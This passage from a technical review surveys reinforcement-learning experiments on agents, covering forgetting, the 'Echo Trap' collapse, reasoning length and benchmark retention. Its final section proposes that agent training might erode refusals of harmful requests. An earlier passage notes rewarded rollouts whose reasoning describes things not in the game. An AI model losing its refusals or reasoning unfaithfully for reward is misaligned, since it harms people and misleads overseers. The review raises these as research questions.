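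The other two tests had a state coverage gap. In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, the agent had practiced only from the seventh room onward, and was then trained with PPO from the beginning of the game. Its success rate in the seventh room dropped considerably before it learned to get there, and never returned to its original level. In the other test, a simulated robot arm could already complete the last two stages of a four-stage task, and the researchers trained it with soft actor-critic, an algorithm that reuses old experience. Plain fine-tuning was no better than starting from an untrained network. With the best method for limiting forgetting, the arm completed all four stages in 80% of attempts.

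A few bad actions can make a long sequence fail, so partial forgetting was enough to cause complete failure. After 100,000 steps, the robot's success rate on the final stage was zero, although the network still gave a high probability to some of the correct actions.

The most useful comparison is between two ways of applying the penalty $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0\|\pi)$, where $\pi_0$ is the pretrained agent and $\pi$ is the current policy. Kickstarting computed the penalty in situations the current policy visited, much as language-model training computes its KL penalty on current rollouts. Replay by behavioral cloning computed it in situations saved from pretraining.

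Kickstarting gave the best NetHack score but failed completely in the other two tests, because it pulled the agent toward its old behavior in the early situations, where that behavior was poor. Replay worked in those two tests because the agent was free to learn the early part while rehearsing the later part. Even in NetHack, kickstarting was poor at preserving the agent's skill at a box-pushing puzzle deep in the dungeon, because early rollouts never reached it. This supports Luo and colleagues' objection that a penalty on current prompts can miss drift on other prompts.

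Wołczyk and colleagues did not test networks with more than a billion parameters or methods that train only some of the weights, so language models might forget less. But a shopping agent that can fill in a checkout form but can't yet find the right product is in much the same position as the robot with the drawer. Its developers could check for forgetting by starting some test runs at the checkout page, much as Wołczyk and colleagues started NetHack test games on deeper levels.

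### A language model in a grid world

Carta and colleagues used PPO to train a language model to act in a grid world. Their method, GLAM, scores each of the six commands by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens. It then divides each score by the sum of all six to get the probability of choosing that command. If the two tokens of *go forward* have probabilities of 0.5 and 0.6, the command's score is 0.30. If the six scores add up to 0.50, the agent goes forward 60% of the time.

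This calculation favors short commands, because every extra token multiplies the command's probability by a number below one. Tan, Zhang and colleagues corrected for this in *True Knowledge Comes from Practice* (2024), which introduced TWOSOME, a similar PPO method for agents in simulated kitchens and homes. They divided each command's log-probability by the number of words in it. Dividing by the number of tokens overcorrects, because the later tokens of a word are usually easy to predict. For example, once the model has written the *ch* of *chop*, it gives *op* a probability of 90% to 99%. Without correction, the agent learned quickly in three of four tasks, but then its performance dropped suddenly.

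Carta and colleagues used a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, a clip range of 0.2, an entropy coefficient of 0.01 and four passes through each batch. They took these settings from earlier work and did not tune them, so the results show only that the settings can work. The entropy coefficient may not suit free text, where the bonus covers the whole vocabulary.

Even with the low learning rate, the weights could change a lot over the full run. Each batch had 1,280 moves and each update used 64 of them, so four passes over the batch made 80 updates. Over 1.5 million moves, that is about 94,000 updates. A weight pushed in the same direction by every update would move by about 0.09, several times the size of a typical weight in the models that Miahi and Belilovsky measured. The published settings also list no KL penalty.

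The agent learned to find objects, pick them up, put them next to each other and unlock doors in rooms with eight irrelevant objects. It succeeded in 80% of attempts after 250,000 moves and 90% after about 600,000. The same network without pretraining still succeeded in less than 20% of attempts after 1.5 million moves.

They then changed the words in the environment. The table gives success rates in percent.

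| Test | Before PPO | After PPO | Random commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained tasks | 11 | 89 | 15 |
| Unfamiliar nouns | 9 | 87 | 15 |
| Invented nouns and adjectives | 11 | 88 | 15 |
| Synonyms for the commands | 2 | 12 | 15 |
| New task: pick up one object, then another | 2 | 12 | 5 |
| Finding an object, all in French | 3 | 2 | 30 |
| Finding an object, only the commands in French | 26 | 15 | 30 |

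These figures come from the paper's appendix, and the main text differs in places. For example, it reports a 13% fall with invented words.

The agent's skill carried over to new objects but not to new names for its commands. When synonyms replaced all its commands, such as *move ahead* for *go forward*, the agent did no better than chance. PPO had apparently tied the skill to particular strings of tokens.

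In the last row, the success rate fell from 26% to 15%. PPO making the agent more confident in its choices is a likelier explanation than forgotten French, because the starting model was no better than chance in that test and had little skill to lose. A confident agent can repeat the same mistake until time runs out, while random moves sometimes reach the object.

PPO also did better than imitation on the task of finding an object, reaching 82%, while the same model trained on an expert program's moves reached 73%. The training method may not explain the whole gap, because imitation used a learning rate 500 times higher and only one pass through the data. Carta and colleagues left the effect on the model's other abilities to future work, so their results don't show how much it forgot.

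### The Echo Trap

An agent can also get worse at the task it is training on. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *RAGEN*, trained small Qwen chat models with both PPO and GRPO in four environments:

- **Bandit:** a choice between a safe option and a risky one that pays more on average.
- **Sokoban:** a puzzle about pushing boxes.
- **Frozen Lake:** a walk across slippery ice, where two moves in three go astray.
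- **WebShop:** a simulated online shop.

In Bandit and Sokoban, success rose at first and then collapsed under both PPO and GRPO, though later under PPO. On Frozen Lake, GRPO was more stable, perhaps because the random slips made it hard for PPO's value model to predict reward. Neither algorithm collapsed in WebShop, where the model started with a high reward.

Early in Bandit training, the agent gave varied reasons for its choices. By step 150, its answers were nearly identical and named the same option without justifying it. Wang and colleagues call this the Echo Trap. Training reinforces wording that happened to appear in successful rollouts. That wording then becomes more common in the next batch, and training reinforces it again.

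The earliest warning of collapse was usually a fall in the standard deviation of reward among rollouts from the same starting point. With PPO on Frozen Lake, this standard deviation dropped at step 40, and the average reward collapsed at step 90. In Bandit, the standard deviation reached its lowest point around step 70, while the reward peaked at step 120. In Sokoban, both fell together near step 10, so there was no early warning. Entropy declined steadily in healthy runs, and sudden rises or erratic changes often accompanied collapse. Spikes in the gradient norm came too late to be useful, since runs seldom recovered after one.

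Low variation in reward is a particular problem for GRPO, which divides by its standard deviation. If 15 of 16 games succeed, each success gets an advantage of 0.26 and the single failure gets −3.9. On Frozen Lake that failure may be bad luck, yet GRPO strongly penalizes every token in it.

The main remedy was to train only on starting points where the reward varied most. With PPO on Frozen Lake, keeping 75% of the rollouts delayed collapse from step 100 to step 140, and keeping 50% prevented it. Removing the KL penalty and raising the upper clip limit to 0.28 also delayed collapse and improved the best success rate. Agents learned faster and generalized better when every update used new rollouts than when five or ten updates shared the same batch.

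In the chat training by Zheng and colleagues, however, the KL penalty helped keep training stable, so its effect seems to depend on the task. Removing it might also reduce some general ability, but Wang and colleagues would not have detected this because they measured success only in their own environments. Their 0.5-billion-parameter agent ended with success rates of only about 21% on Sokoban and Frozen Lake, so more capable agents may behave differently.

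The agents also reasoned less as training went on. Over 200 steps, the average reasoning before an action fell from 307 tokens to 90 in Sokoban and from 66 to 18 in Bandit. Shorter reasoning isn't necessarily worse, and in Sokoban, agents trained without reasoning did about as well as those trained to reason. But when a test reversed which Bandit options were risky, agents trained to reason succeeded 68% of the time, compared with 56% for those trained without reasoning. The reward depended mainly on the outcome, so some rollouts earned high rewards even though their reasoning described things that weren't in the game.

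### Forgetting the instructions that training depends on

Forgetting eventually stopped training from working in *Natural Language Actor-Critic* (Hong, Liu and colleagues, 2025). The method used a single language model to choose an action, predict in words what would happen next, judge the action and write a better one. It then trained the model to produce the improved action directly. This is supervised training that can reuse old experience, so it is neither PPO nor GRPO.

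Some of those jobs depended entirely on prompting. For example, the model was not directly trained to rewrite its actions and relied on written instructions. As training changed the weights, it became worse at following those instructions. Its rewritten actions were also its training examples, so those presumably got worse too. In every run, the score eventually fell to zero.

Hong and colleagues usually avoided the collapse by stopping training early. They also tested KL penalties that kept the model close to its original behavior when it rewrote actions and when it built the predictions used as training targets. These penalties prevented the collapse and allowed longer training, but the extra training did not significantly improve final performance.

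The penalties applied to the prompts where the model needed the ability it was at risk of losing, much as replay did in the experiments by Wołczyk and colleagues. This collapse was easy to notice because the method relied on the ability it was destroying. A PPO agent that only has to choose game commands could lose the ability to follow other instructions while its reward kept rising.

### Reasoning before acting can narrow the choice

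Many agents write out reasoning before each action. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *When Instinct Guides and Insight Grounds*, found that this lowers the entropy of the action that follows. Once an agent has written "I need to go to the kitchen", it is very likely to go to the kitchen. They argue that this limits exploration during reinforcement learning.

The table gives success rates in percent, with and without reasoning, for Qwen2.5 models trained on WebShop and on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks described in text.

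| Model and task | GRPO: with / without | PPO: with / without |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, ALFWorld | 72.8 / 83.6 | 64.6 / 61.4 |
| 1.5B, WebShop | 60.1 / 62.8 | 51.5 / 49.6 |
| 7B, ALFWorld | 77.6 / 86.8 | 80.4 / 82.3 |
| 7B, WebShop | 66.1 / 72.9 | 68.7 / 67.4 |

The evidence for acting without reasoning is much weaker for PPO than for GRPO. Removing the reasoning helped GRPO in all four cases but lowered success with PPO in three of them.

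Entropy measured after the reasoning can also understate how much an agent explores. Suppose that while reasoning, the agent decides to go north in half its rollouts and south in the other half, and always follows its decision. The entropy of the action given the reasoning is zero, yet the agent tries both directions. To measure this exploration, researchers would need to sample the reasoning many times in the same situation and count the different actions that result.

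Zhang and Zhang propose training in two stages, both with GRPO. In the first stage, the agent acts and then explains its action. In the second, it returns to reasoning before it acts. On ALFWorld, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's success rate was 73% with ordinary GRPO, 78% with an added entropy bonus and 83% with two-stage training. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the figures were 78%, 82% and 86%. The method seems to help these agents learn, but it was tested only in the two training environments, so the results don't show whether it affects forgetting.

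### General ability and refusals after agent training

Tan and colleagues tested their model on general benchmarks before and after PPO. They froze LLaMA-7B, trained low-rank adapters with about 4.2 million weights, and used no KL penalty. They used each batch only once because repeated updates on the same data had made training unstable. One agent learned to find a pancake and heat it in a microwave. Another learned to collect snacks, turn on a television and sit down to watch.

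Both agents matched or beat the starting model on three of the four benchmarks. Their scores rose from 42% to 43% on ARC-Challenge (school science questions) and from 57% to 58% on HellaSwag, and stayed at 79% on PIQA (everyday physical reasoning). On MMLU, scores fell from 33% to 32% for the pancake agent and to 30% for the television agent.

Tan and colleagues conclude that there was no significant loss, which is fair for the first three benchmarks. But on MMLU, where random guessing scores 25%, the starting model was only 8 points above chance, and the television agent lost 3 of those points. The test has about 14,000 questions, so sampling noise is unlikely to explain the whole drop.

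All four benchmarks are multiple-choice, so they don't test whether the agent would still write a good answer to an ordinary request. An agent that replied to such a request with a household command could still score well. The result is consistent with the tool-use experiment by Shenfeld and colleagues, where GRPO left general benchmarks almost unchanged, but it is weaker evidence about longer runs that update every weight, such as the one by Carta and colleagues.

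None of these agent experiments tested whether the models still refused harmful requests. Agent training could weaken refusals even without harmful examples. If every training task is harmless and only finishing it earns a reward, refusing earns nothing, and the policy learns to continue instead of refusing. A KL penalty computed only on those harmless tasks might not prevent this. Wang and colleagues and Hong and colleagues started from chat models, so they could have compared refusals before and after training. The comparison should include both conversational questions and requests that the agent can carry out with its tools, since a model might refuse to describe a harmful act but perform it when the request looks like another task.
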